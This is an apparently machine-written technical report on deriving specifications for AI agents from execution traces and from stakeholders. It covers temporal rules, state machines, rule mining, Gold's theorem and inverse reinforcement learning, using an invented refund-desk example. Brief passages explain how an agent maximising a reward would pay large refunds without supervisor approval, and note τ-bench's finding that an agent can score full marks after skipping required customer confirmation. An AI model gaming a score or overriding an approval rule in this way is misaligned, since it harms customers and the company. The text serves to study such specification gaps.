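# Inferring Specifications from Behaviour and Eliciting Them from Stakeholders for AI Agents

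## What a specification for an AI agent is and where it can come from

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in several steps and chooses each step itself. Most current agents are LLM agents, in which a large language model reads the situation, calls a tool such as a database or a payment system, reads the result and continues. Someone who wants an agent to take over a piece of work must convey what the work is, either by showing the agent records of the work or by telling it what they want. People already do both. A few products learn an office task from a screen recording, and chatbot users type instructions.

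A *specification* is a statement of what an agent should do, must do or must not do. An *inferred specification* comes from records of behaviour, while an *elicited specification* comes from what people say when asked. The people to ask are the *stakeholders*, meaning anyone who uses, runs, pays for or is affected by the agent. They want different things. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025), a paper on designing agents for businesses, advises designers to list the stakeholders and then decide which of them are the principals, the people the system should benefit most.

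The basic record of behaviour is a *trace*, which lists in order what a program, person or agent did in one run. *LedgerAgent* (2026) contains one from a simulated shop. A customer asks to return a tablet and have the $989.70 refunded to a credit card. The agent looks up the customer's profile and orders, finds the tablet, and offers to send the money to the customer's Mastercard. The shop's policy forbids this because the customer paid with a gift card. A reader needs the policy to see that the offer is a mistake, because nothing in the look-ups and messages shows it. Some traces carry an *outcome label*, which records whether the run succeeded or was acceptable. Some are *demonstrations*, meaning that someone did the task and recorded it to show how it is done. Most office logs are not demonstrations, because the staff were just doing their jobs.

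Researchers have studied how to check agents far more than how to work out what to check them against. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, surveyed 355 papers on building LLM-based agents and found that 215 contribute to testing and 26 to requirements. Research also favours behaviour as a source of specifications, at least for *skills*, the files of written instructions that an LLM agent loads when a task calls for them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, report that deriving skills from past runs is the most heavily studied way of getting them. They say skills written by experts are more precise, especially about safety rules and tacit judgment. However, expert-written skills take longer to produce.

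### An invented refund desk

This report's running example, including its figures, is invented. A company wants an agent to take over refunds from its staff, and it has logs of 1,000 cases they handled.

- Staff paid 100 refunds above $200. A supervisor had approved 92 of them.
- Staff sent 40 refunds to a different card from the one the customer had paid with. A phone call to the customer came before every one.
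- Every refund went out on a weekday, because the office closed at weekends.
- Staff accepted late returns from 40 of 50 customers who wrote in the company's main language, and from 25 of 50 customers who wrote in another language.

A careful newcomer with only the log would probably notice all of these patterns but would have trouble telling which matter. Because the weekday pattern has no exceptions and the approval pattern has eight, ranking them by regularity would put "pay refunds only on weekdays" above "get approval for large refunds", which is surely the wrong order.

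### One requirement in four forms

Suppose the company does want the approval pattern, in which a supervisor must first approve any refund above $200. An engineer can write this down in at least four ways, which differ more than they seem to.

**A temporal rule.** Linear temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use it to monitor agents, and one of their examples is close to the refund desk: "Do not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization." *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) supplies a general pattern for such rules, in which a risky action needs a matching approval earlier in the trace. For refunds it becomes

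□ (refund_above_200 → ◆ approved)

The box means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some point up to now". So whenever a refund above $200 goes out, an approval must already have been given. Under this formula, one approval covers every later large refund in the same trace. If that is too loose, the engineer has to tie the approval to the particular refund, perhaps within a time limit. The formula also doesn't define "approved", so someone has to decide whether, for example, a supervisor's "fine by me" in a chat window counts. Alamdari and colleagues use a *labelling function* for this, which reads the raw inputs and outputs and marks which of the rule's terms are true at each step.

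**A state machine.** The same rule can run as a small machine that starts in one state and moves with each event:

| Current state | Supervisor approves | Staff pay $200 or less | Staff pay more than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved (start) | Approved | Not approved | Violation |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The table contains the same logic as the formula, including the unresolved question about a second large refund. Its advantage is that a program can use it to follow a case event by event and raise an alarm as soon as the machine enters the violation state.

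A **reward function** scores states or actions, and developers train or tell the agent to maximise the score. For the refund desk, it might give 1 point for each case that ends with the right refund and subtract *c* points for each large refund made without approval. If a large refund is due and the supervisor is out, leaving the case open earns 0 and paying anyway earns 1 − *c*, so an agent that maximises the score pays whenever *c* is below 1. The temporal rule allows no such trade-off between approval and a correct refund. A reward function can also omit a rule altogether. In *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) multiply two scores of 0 or 1, one for whether the shop's database ends in the expected state and one for whether the agent told the customer the necessary facts. They point out that an agent can earn full marks after issuing a return without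 the customer's explicit confirmation, even though their written policy requires it.

A specification can be a **written instruction**, such as "Before you pay a refund above $200, get a supervisor's approval. If no supervisor is available, leave the case open and tell the customer when to expect an answer." Most LLM agents receive their specifications in this form. The second sentence says what to do while waiting, which the formula and the table leave out. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) proposes a more structured version, a "behavior contract" with separate entries for what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it should ask for clarification, decline to draw a conclusion, or pass the case to a person. Song also insists on distinguishing missing evidence from a confirmed "no". If the approvals database is down, for example, the agent should not conclude that the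 supervisor refused. However, a plainly worded instruction can be read in several ways, and automatic translation into formal rules often loses its meaning.

An agent's specification, whatever its form, needs more than a list of right outputs. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) adds what the agent may do, to which resources, under whose authority, and when control returns to a human. The refund log is a poor source of evidence about when control should return, because humans had control in all 1,000 cases.

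### Does it comply, and is it the right specification?

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether the agent meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification, and the agent built to it, match what people want. NASA's systems engineering handbook ties verification to proof that a product meets each "shall" statement, and validation to what the customer and other stakeholders expect of the product in the setting where it will be used.

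Suppose the refund agent has "pay only on weekdays" in its specification, obeys it, and passes verification every week. A customer who writes on Friday night still waits until Monday, even though the reason for the rule disappeared along with the human staff. Or suppose the agent accepts 80% of late returns from customers who write in the main language and 50% of those from other customers. This matches the record exactly, but the company may well be horrified by it.

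Verification is the easier check to automate. Alamdari and colleagues used a language model to label the events in a log and a formal checker to reason about their order. With this split, even small labelling models matched or beat frontier models that judged the logs on their own. But the experiments took the rules as given. Ge and colleagues remark about this work that finding an adequate set of obligations and validating that they match what stakeholders intend has to happen earlier, and that a compliance score does not measure it.

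### What was done and what ought to be done

The log cannot settle validation as well, because it records only what happened, while a requirement expresses what someone wants. The software engineer Michael Jackson borrows terms from grammar for this distinction, calling statements of fact *indicative* and statements of a wish *optative*. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a requirement as optative because it is a condition that the customer wants to make true by installing the machine. If a log shows that supervisors approved 92 of 100 large refunds, it does not follow that supervisors ought to approve large refunds, however many cases are counted. Jackson adds that people and programs have some properties already and that others want them to have further ones. This makes the two kinds of property easy to mix up when the data describe people at work.

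Programmers face a version of this problem when they inherit software without documentation. They can run it and step through it to find out what it does. According to the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a standard handbook of the profession, the hard part is finding out what it is *intended* to do. The handbook defines a defect as an observable difference between the two, so someone who knows only what the program does cannot recognise a defect. Similarly, someone who sees only the eight large refunds without approval cannot tell whether they were slips, permitted exceptions, or refunds that a supervisor approved in person without anyone recording it.

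Getting from a log to a specification requires assuming that most of the recorded behaviour was right. Under that assumption, the 92 approvals become a rule and the eight other cases become violations. But the same assumption would also turn the weekday pattern into a rule. That would be a *false rule*, one that fits the data but that nobody requires, and every Saturday refund it flagged would be a *false alarm*, a reported violation that is not a fault. The phone calls are harder to judge. Staff may have called to make sure that the request came from the customer, or because they had no other safe way to take down a new card number. In the second case, an agent with a secure web form would not need to call. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026), a study of rules mined from event records, repeats an old criticism that rule learning tends to confuse things that occur together with things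 that imply one another, and concludes that mined rules cannot be read as causal.

Asking people avoids this gap because they can state their wishes directly, but it assumes that they know what they need and will say it. Ge and colleagues describe stakeholders' needs as possibly tacit, ambiguous or conflicting. *Tacit knowledge* is what people know and use but do not, or cannot, put into words. The SWEBOK Guide names incompleteness and ambiguity as the two main problems with requirements in real projects. Incompleteness here means that a need exists but the engineers never learn of it. For example, a refund manager may forget to mention the phone calls because everybody makes them.

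Jackson's scheme also relates the specification to the environment, and this affects both sources. He writes the relation as E, S ⊢ R, where R is the requirement, E is what holds in the environment anyway, S is the specification of the machine's own conduct (a narrower use of the word than the one above), and ⊢ means that R follows from E and S together. For the refund desk, R might be that the company pays only people it owes money to. S is the approval rule. E has to include something like "supervisors look at a case before they approve it". If supervisors approve without looking, the agent can satisfy S every time while R fails. Jackson also warns that E must describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and that human habits are notoriously hard to predict. The log shows how supervisors behaved when a colleague occasionally brought them a case. They may behave differently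 when an agent sends them sixty requests in a morning.

### Counting right and wrong rules

The usual measures for comparing an inferred specification with an elicited one are *precision*, the share of the rules in a set that people actually require, and *recall*, the share of the required rules that the set contains. Suppose a tool infers four rules from the refund log: approval above $200, a call before using a different card, weekdays only, and late returns only for customers who write in the main language. The company confirms the first two, rejects the others, and has three more requirements that the 1,000 cases never tested. Precision is 2 out of 4, or 50%, and recall is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 44% here. The same calculations apply to a list of rules elicited through interviews.

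Counting only exact matches ignores rules that are nearly right. *Seqret* (2025), which mines rules from sequences of events, gives partial credit when computing recall by pairing each true rule with the most similar mined rule and averaging the similarities.

For state machines, researchers usually count traces instead. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) defines precision as the percentage of traces generated by the inferred machine that the true machine accepts, and recall as the percentage of the true machine's traces that the inferred machine accepts. These figures are easy to misread because the same mistake lowers a different measure depending on whether one counts rules or traces. A false "weekdays only" rule lowers precision in a count of rules, but in a count of traces it lowers recall, because the machine rejects legitimate Saturday refunds. A missing rule lowers recall in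 a count of rules, but in a count of traces it lowers precision, because the machine can generate forbidden traces. Anyone comparing figures across studies has to check what each study counted.

Fit to the log is different from both measures. The weekday rule fits 100% of the refunds and the approval rule fits 92% of the large ones, but nobody can tell from these percentages which rule the company requires. A set of rules can also fit the log less well than each rule does alone. If two rules each hold in 92% of the same cases, both may hold together in as few as 84%. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) found specifications mined from real logs in which every rule met the chosen threshold but the specification as a whole fell below it. The paper analyses how well specifications match the logs, "regardless of the semantics of the discovered specifications".

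Measuring precision and recall also requires a reference specification, which can itself be wrong. *Adversarial Specification Mining* used 11 published reference models of software components, and the researchers corrected one after the tool under test found behaviour that contradicted it. The problem is worse for a refund desk, which has no published reference. Someone has to elicit the required rules from the company's staff, and a company that already had a complete list would have little reason to infer one from its log.

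## Mining rules and state machines from execution traces

Software engineers were in the refund company's position long before LLM agents existed. Their programs ran, but they usually had no written list of the rules those programs should follow and little desire to write one. By about 2000 this had become a nuisance, because new tools could search all of a program's possible runs for mistakes, but only once someone had defined what counted as a mistake. In 2002 Ammons, Bodík and Larus proposed in *Mining Specifications* that the definition be taken from the program's own runs, which they called *specification mining*. The term now covers any automatic extraction of rules, invariants or state machines from traces.

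### From a running program to a state machine

Their method recovers the rules for using an *application programming interface* (API), the set of calls through which one piece of software uses another. In one example, the API for network connections, a server has to create a socket (its end of a connection), prepare it with two further calls, accept each incoming connection, read and write, and close everything it opened. The method derives such a rule from traces in six steps.

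1. A tracer swaps each call to the API for a version that does the same job and also writes down the call's name, arguments and result.
2. An annotator links each call that produces a value to the later calls that use it. If one call returns socket 7 and another closes socket 7, they belong together. An expert has to specify, once for each API, which arguments create or change an object and which merely use it.
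3. An extractor cuts the trace into short *scenarios*. The user picks a kind of call as the seed, and the extractor gathers a limited number of linked calls before and after each occurrence. It also swaps concrete values for standard names, so that two scenarios that treat different sockets in the same way look the same.
4. A learner builds a probabilistic automaton, meaning a state machine with a frequency on every transition. It starts from a tree containing every scenario and merges states that are likely to continue in the same ways. The merged machine can have loops, and it accepts some scenarios that nobody recorded.
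5. A program called the corer deletes the transitions that a run is unlikely to take, then discards the frequencies.
6. A person reads what is left and accepts or corrects it.

To decide which transitions are rare enough to delete, the corer calculates how likely a run is to pass through each one at least once. A plain count would make the start and end of a scenario look rare, because they happen once while a read-and-write loop may repeat a thousand times.

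In the refund desk example, each refund above $200 is one scenario. Staff went to payment without an approval in 8 of the 100 scenarios, so that transition has a likelihood of 8%. The corer deletes the transition if the cutoff is 10%, which produces the approval rule, but keeps it if the cutoff is 5%, so the machine permits unapproved refunds.

A cutoff makes sense only if common behaviour is mostly correct. Ammons and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, reasoning that a program in use has presumably passed some tests. The assumption proved shaky when they tried the method on programs for X11, a windowing system. Under the X11 manual's rule for cut and paste, a program that claims ownership of the selected text must pass on the time stamp of the event that triggered the claim. The miner did not find this rule when trained on the traces of all the programs, because several programs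 broke it.

So they went through the programs one at a time. They mined a machine from the first program's trace, had an expert check it, and tested the next trace against it. When a trace failed, the expert looked at why. If the trace obeyed the manual, they added it to the training set and mined a more general machine. Otherwise they left it out. The final machine had six states and nine transitions and matched the manual's rule very closely.

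Of the 15 traces after the first, four passed and needed no inspection, and 11 failed. Six failed because the machine was still too narrow. Three failed because programs used the selection mechanism for their own communication protocol, which was harmless and led the researchers to suggest clarifying the manual. The other two failed because of bugs.

That is a good result for a few minutes of recording per program, but it depended heavily on the manual. Without a written rule, the expert would have had trouble sorting the 11 failures, and the refund company doesn't have a manual. The experiment also gives some idea of how well a cutoff can replace a person. The expert's and the corer's results differed on 5 of the 27 states in the last automaton. The expert kept states with likelihoods of 5%, 6% and 9% and removed others with 13% and 20%. The refund desk's 8% falls in the range where the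 results differed.

### Properties that no run contradicts

Daikon, the best-known miner of the same period, looks for *invariants*, properties that hold every time a program reaches a certain point. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes its simple generate-and-check method. Daikon starts with a fixed list of property templates. For example, a variable may be constant, never zero, or always within a range, and one variable may always be smaller than another or a linear function of it. Daikon fills in these templates with the program's variables at the start and end of each procedure, then goes through the recorded values and drops a candidate at the first value that contradicts it. By 2007, the list had grown to 75 kinds of property (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection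 of likely invariants*).

Many candidates survive only because the program ran a few times, so Daikon also estimates how easily each survivor could have arisen by chance. Suppose a variable takes values in a range of size *r* that includes zero, and none of *s* recorded values is zero. If all values were equally likely, the probability of this would be

(1 − 1/*r*)^*s*

Daikon reports "never zero" only if this number is below a limit that the user sets. With *r* = 100 and a limit of 0.01, Daikon needs 459 observations. The 2001 paper uses 0.01 for its demonstrations but recommends a much smaller limit in practice, because a tool that tests millions of candidates at 0.01 would report thousands of coincidences. The limit only helps to decide which invariants are worth showing to a programmer. Ernst and colleagues warn that it does not measure how likely an invariant is to be correct for all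 inputs.

In one of their first tests, Ernst and colleagues ran Daikon on a textbook program that adds up the numbers in an array, using 100 random arrays with between 7 and 13 elements. Daikon found every condition in the textbook's specification. It also found one that the program depends on but the textbook's author had left out, that the variable for the array's length equals the actual length. Daikon also reported that the length is always between 7 and 13, which is true of the test arrays but useless as a requirement. That condition disappeared when the researchers used arrays of more varied lengths. The 2007 paper has a similar example, a stack whose elements are never null only because no test put a null on it. Ernst and colleagues still consider such output valuable because it shows a gap in the tests.

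Sometimes a property that a person expected is useful because Daikon did not report it. Two programmers used Daikon's output while extending an undocumented 563-line program for replacing text. They believed that one position in the pattern array always came strictly before another, but Daikon reported only that it never came after. They looked up the runs in which the two positions were equal and found an array overflow that had apparently gone unnoticed despite a suite of 5,542 test cases.

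This method works less well on the refund log than on the textbook program. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 cases ended in a refund. A Daikon-style tool would drop the approval rule at the first of the eight unapproved refunds. The weekday rule has no counterexample, so the tool would test whether the pattern could be due to chance. If staff had been equally likely to pay on any day of the week, the probability of 900 weekday payments in a row would be (5/7)^900, or roughly 1 in 10^131. The test correctly rules out coincidence, but the pattern reflects the office's opening days rather than a requirement.

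### Support and confidence

Other miners tolerate exceptions and score each if-then rule with two numbers. The *support* of a rule is the fraction of all cases that satisfy both its condition and its conclusion (some tools report the count instead). Its *confidence* is the fraction of cases satisfying the condition that also satisfy the conclusion. For the approval rule, support is 92/1,000 = 0.092 and confidence is 92/100 = 0.92.

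| If … | then … | Condition holds | Both hold | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the refund is above $200 | a supervisor approved it first | 100 | 92 | 0.092 | 0.92 |
| the refund goes to a different card | staff phoned the customer first | 40 | 40 | 0.040 | 1.00 |
| staff pay a refund | they pay it on a weekday | 900 | 900 | 0.900 | 1.00 |
| a main-language customer returns an item late | staff accept it | 50 | 40 | 0.040 | 0.80 |

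The user of such a miner sets a minimum confidence and a minimum support. A minimum confidence of 0.90 removes the language rule and keeps the other three. Raising it to 0.95 also removes the approval rule. Raising the minimum support to 0.05 removes the rule about phone calls, which may be the desk's only protection against fraud on these refunds. No pair of minimums keeps the approval rule and removes the weekday rule, because the weekday rule has higher support and higher confidence.

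This is partly because a requirement that people follow by choice will have exceptions, unlike one that is impossible to break. Requiring high support also favours patterns that occur in every case, but the rules that matter most to a company often concern rare cases.

### Gold's theorem

A mined rule can be too narrow, like "at most 13 elements", or too broad, like a state machine that permits unapproved refunds. Further correct runs will eventually break a rule that is too narrow, but they can't be used to detect one that is too broad, because every correct run fits it. E. Mark Gold proved a theorem about this difficulty in 1967, and *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short version of the proof.

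A *language* is a set of strings, which here could be the set of permitted action sequences. A learner is any procedure that receives examples one at a time and guesses a language after each. Every example belongs to the true language, and every string in that language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, whatever the order of the examples.

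By Gold's theorem, no learner can learn a class of languages from positive examples alone if the class contains an infinite chain of growing languages, L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …, and their union, L∞.

For the proof idea, let Lₙ be the rule that staff may send a customer at most *n* reminders before they close a case, and let L∞ be the rule that there is no limit. An adversary shows the learner cases with at most one reminder until it settles on L₁, then adds cases with two until it settles on L₂, and so on. The learner now has three options, all bad:

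- It keeps following. Then it changes its guess forever, and it has failed to learn L∞, which is the true language of this endless series.
- It stops following at, say, L₅. Then the adversary keeps showing cases from L₆, and the learner never gets there.
- It jumps to "no limit" after seeing at most five reminders. Then the adversary goes on showing cases with at most five, the true rule is L₅, and the learner is wrong.

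A small state machine can express each of these rules, so the theorem applies to any attempt to recover an arbitrary state machine from correct runs alone.

Johnson wrote his article because people kept misreading Gold's theorem. Any single language is still learnable under the theorem, since a learner that always guesses "at most three reminders" is right whenever that is the rule. The proof depends only on how the languages in the class are related, not on how complicated they are. It also covers every learner, including one with a built-in preference such as choosing the simplest rule. A miner that asks an LLM for the most sensible limit on reminders is therefore still a learner in Gold's sense. It may well guess right more often, but the knowledge behind that improvement comes from the LLM's training and not from the log.

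Negative examples would solve this problem, as would someone who answers the learner's questions. Traces seldom contain negative examples, because a log records what happened. An employee who considers a refund and decides against it often leaves no entry, and companies don't issue forbidden refunds just to create labelled examples. Outcome labels are of limited help, because a run can fail without breaking any rule or complete its task by breaking one, as with the unconfirmed returns in τ-bench.

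Ammons and colleagues choose a more modest goal than learning the exact set of correct scenarios. They look for a machine that generates scenarios with roughly the right probabilities. Even this has no efficient general solution, so they use a learner that works well in practice but comes with no guarantee. They also point out that Gold's setting assumes every example is correct. If the log may contain any number of mistakes, it is compatible with any specification, and the miner has no basis for choosing one. The assumption that common behaviour is mostly correct provides that basis.

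### State machines of LLM agents

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) mine state machines from the runs of LLM agents. They first label each message in a trace with one of a small number of activities, usually the name of the tool that the agent called. They then put all the activity sequences into one tree and merge all the states that the agent entered through the same activity. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and runs the code, the two "search" states become one and the machine has a loop. Finally, they delete transitions that occurred only once, unless that would leave a state with no outgoing transition.

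They did this for twelve public datasets of coding, web browsing, desktop work, customer service and other tasks, and got machines with 7 to 43 states. To test each machine, they replayed held-out runs and measured the share of steps it could follow. The average was at least 0.997 on every dataset. On the eight labelled datasets of real runs, the machines rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real sequences with the steps shuffled, so they don't just accept everything. The machines were worse at detecting a missing step, rejecting between 61% and 98% of sequences with one activity removed, depending on the dataset.

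The machines are small because the merging leaves one state per activity plus a start state. The datasets have 6 to 42 activities, so the machines must have 7 to 43 states, however complicated the agents are.

Cho and colleagues deal with Gold's limit by giving up on the process that generated the runs. They aim only at a graph of which activity has directly followed which. With a fixed list of activities there are finitely many such graphs, so there is no endless chain, and enough runs will show every transition. They also work out how many are enough. If the graph has *r* transitions, each appears in a run with probability at least *p*, and the runs are independent, then

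*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ)

runs reveal the whole graph with probability at least 1 − δ. For SWE-agent, a coding agent whose graph has 51 transitions, this gives 693 runs with *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. For a transition that appears in one run in a thousand, the same formula asks for about 6,900.

However, the machine's state records only the last activity. Suppose staff handling refunds always get approval, then look up the payment details, then pay, while in other cases they begin with a look-up. The machine then contains the steps "start to look-up" and "look-up to pay", so it accepts a look-up followed by payment without approval, even if nobody has ever done this. The approval rule needs a state that persists until payment, and this construction cannot produce one. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence made of familiar pairs can pass. The choice of activities also matters. If the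 activity is just the name of the refund tool, a refund to the wrong card, like the one the LedgerAgent shop's policy forbids, looks the same as a refund to the right one.

An agent's next activity can often be predicted from its most recent ones. Cho and colleagues had a language model predict the next activity using the state machine's estimate of what usually comes next. On all eight datasets they compared, the model did better with this estimate than with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that extracts typical workflows from successful runs. The gain ranged from 0.8 percentage points on airline customer service to 25.3 on one of the coding datasets. Accuracy depended heavily on how the information was presented. On retail customer service, a short list of likely continuations gave 65.1% correct predictions, while a full description of the machine gave 52.2%, slightly below the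 earlier method's 52.9%. The machine's own predictions are nearly identical to those from a table of which activity follows which, so the machine adds little here beyond a convenient way to store the counts.

The failure results bear more directly on specifications. The researchers measure failure prediction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using replay alone as the risk score gave about 0.50, because failed runs fit the machine as well as successful ones. This is expected, since the researchers built the machine from both. A replay score of 0.997 therefore means that the machine describes the agent's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. If an agent regularly pays refunds to the wrong card, the machine built from its runs will include that error and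 still replay them perfectly.

The researchers had to add outcome labels to predict failure. They trained a classifier on features such as how often a run visits each state, how many errors occur there and how improbable its transitions are, and reached an AUROC of up to 0.941. A web article of the same name, *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), reports that the best single predictor for SWE-agent was whether the run ever reached the "submit" state. 94.8% of successful runs reached it, compared with 55.7% of failed runs. This is useful to an operator, but it is obvious without mining traces that an agent should submit its work.

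Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that can stop a run early. On SWE-agent, it raised an alarm 32% of the way through a run on average, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged failed. But 84.3% of all runs failed, and flagging every run would have given a slightly higher F1 score (0.914 against 0.904). On a ranking measure, which the high failure rate does not distort, the features scored 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run, so they provide some early signal, but not a strong one.

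In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, researchers mined a separate machine from the runs of each of four language models, and the main transitions overlapped by 80% to 92%. A single machine also replayed all four models' runs without error, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had used runs from all four to build it. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape these machines more than the model does. If so, a machine mined from an agent's traces partly reproduces the set-up its developers chose, including the omission of any rule they forgot.

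### Few examples and deliberate counterexamples

A failed run can act as a negative example when the failure itself is what the rule should forbid. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs this way in small games. Its miner takes successful and failed runs and looks for a temporal rule that holds in all the successful ones and separates them from the failures. The miner also works directly with numbers, whereas most temporal miners need an engineer to define true-or-false events beforehand, like "refund_above_200" in the approval formula. A program synthesiser first finds how the variables change from step to step, for example that a coordinate goes up or down by one, and the miner then looks for rules about those changes.

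In one game, a player must cross a frozen lake to a goal while avoiding three holes. From two successful and two failed runs, the miner correctly learned that the player must eventually reach the goal, but it also learned that the player must never move up. The second rule is not part of the game, but it distinguished the successful runs from the failed ones. The researchers generated a player from the two rules, and it walked down into a hole. They added this run to the failures and mined again. The new rule was to avoid two of the holes, and the next player fell into the third. After one more round, the rule covered all three. The rule compares the player's position with the positions of the holes, so it also works on lakes with different layouts. Across the games tested, 20 or fewer examples were enough to produce players that won every time on new configurations.

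Twenty examples is far fewer than the thousands of runs in the agent datasets, but the false rule went away only because the player acted on it and fell in twice. A fall in a game does no harm, and the game registers it immediately. A refund agent that learned this way would first have to pay the wrong people, and someone would have to notice the mistake.

With ordinary software, we can look for counterexamples to a mined rule before anyone relies on it. In *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM-Generated Counterexamples*, Balestra, Nolasco and colleagues (2026) ask LLMs to write tests that try to break the assertions found by SpecFuzzer, a miner that, like Daikon, infers properties from program runs. The tests eliminated up to 11.68% of the invalid assertions and raised precision by up to 7% without reducing recall. This method takes little effort, but it leaves most of the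 invalid assertions in place. It also requires running the program on new inputs, and the refund company can't do the same with its staff to see what they would do on a Saturday. If it tested the office's payment software instead, and the software refused weekend payments, the weekday rule would survive as a true statement about the software.

LLMs can also propose properties themselves. *SemLoc* (2026) compares this approach with Daikon's mining for finding the faulty line in a program. Daikon, given only the passing tests, inferred 78 invariants per program, while the LLMs wrote 3.4. In the same pipeline, the LLMs' properties ranked the faulty line first in 32.2% of the programs, compared with 3.8% for Daikon's, and adding Daikon's invariants to the LLMs' made the results worse. The comparison is uneven because the LLMs were also given the failing tests as negative examples. Still, it is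 evidence against mining as many properties as possible and hoping that the important ones are among them.

A related experiment, *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026), hides a program's code from the LLM and shows it only the tests and some observations from running them. The LLM then writes a contract for each procedure, a formal statement of what the procedure requires and guarantees, and a separate step checks the contract against the code. A test usually contains the result its author expected, so the LLM sees evidence of what someone intended as well as how the program behaves. At a refund desk, the closest equivalent would be worked examples from new staff training, if the company has any.

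## Learning reward functions from demonstrations and choices

A rule miner treats the eight large refunds that staff paid without approval as either mistakes or counterexamples. A reward function allows a third interpretation, that staff value approval to some degree and usually, but not always, act accordingly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies the reward function and a program looks for a *policy*, a way of choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from observed behaviour that follows some policy and estimates the reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents three algorithms for this.

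### Reasons to infer a reward

Developers could write the reward by hand instead. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that for a self-driving car, they would have to list everything a good driver does and weight each item, including how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. According to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, engineers who try this often spend a lot of effort adjusting the weights until the behaviour they want scores highest.

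They could also skip the reward and copy the driver's actions. Ng and Russell preferred a reward because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". An agent that copied the refund desk would pay 8% of large refunds without approval, and it would have no example to follow on a Saturday. With the right reward, it could work out what to do on a Saturday and might outperform the staff. In simulations reported in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011), policies computed from inferred rewards scored higher than the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own reward.

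Ng and Russell began with an expert who never errs. Call the expert's action in every state *a*₁. A reward *R* explains the expert's behaviour if, for every other action *a*,

(*P*ₐ₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0

Here *R* lists the reward of each state, *P*ₐ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action *a*, *I* is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (*I* − γ*P*ₐ₁)⁻¹*R* is the total reward the expert can expect from each state onwards. So the condition is that no other action leads, on average, to better states than the expert's action does.

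A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, and usually many other rewards do too. Ng and Russell select among these using two heuristics. They favour rewards that make the expert's action better than the next best by a wide margin, and rewards that are small and differ from zero in only a few states. Both heuristics are sensible, but the researchers chose them rather than inferring them from the data.

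The choice of reward may not matter for imitation. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The choice matters much more if the company wants to read the reward as a specification or use it under new conditions.

### The noisy-choice model

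Taken literally, Ng and Russell's condition leaves only rewards under which approval makes no difference, because staff sometimes got approval and sometimes didn't. Later methods allow for errors and assume that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The usual formula for the probability that a person in state *s* takes action *a* is

P(*a* | *s*, *R*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′))

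where the sum runs over all the actions *a*′ available in that state. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a* now and acting in the best possible way from then on, with later rewards discounted by γ. It therefore includes consequences that arrive much later, such as an audit. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow *Q*. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person picks the best action almost every time.

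Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate reward, given the recorded actions *D*:

P(*R* | *D*) ∝ P(*R*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *R*) × P(*a*₂ | *s*₂, *R*) × …

The subscripts now number the steps of the record. P(*R*) is the *prior*, the plausibility of the reward before anyone looked at the data. The denominator in the choice formula can't be dropped, because it depends on *R*. Without it, a reward under which every action was excellent would score higher than one under which only the good actions were. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis describe an earlier Bayesian method that left the denominator out, and they call the omission ad hoc.

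No program can score every possible reward, so the method draws samples. It picks a reward and a β from the prior, computes how a person with that reward and β would act, and uses this to calculate the probability of the recorded actions. It then moves to the new pair or stays with the previous one, with odds that depend on how well each explains those actions. After many rounds, the pairs it has visited approximate the posterior distribution.

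### The approval rule as a reward

For a large refund, suppose staff have two options, to ask a supervisor first or to pay straight away. If Δ is the difference in *Q* between asking and not asking, the formula becomes

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

Staff asked in 92 of 100 cases. Setting P(ask) to 0.92 and solving gives

βΔ = ln(0.92 / 0.08) ≈ 2.44

The log is strong evidence that staff care about approval to some extent. If they didn't (βΔ = 0), a log like this one would be about 10¹⁸ times less probable. But the calculation determines only the product of β and Δ.

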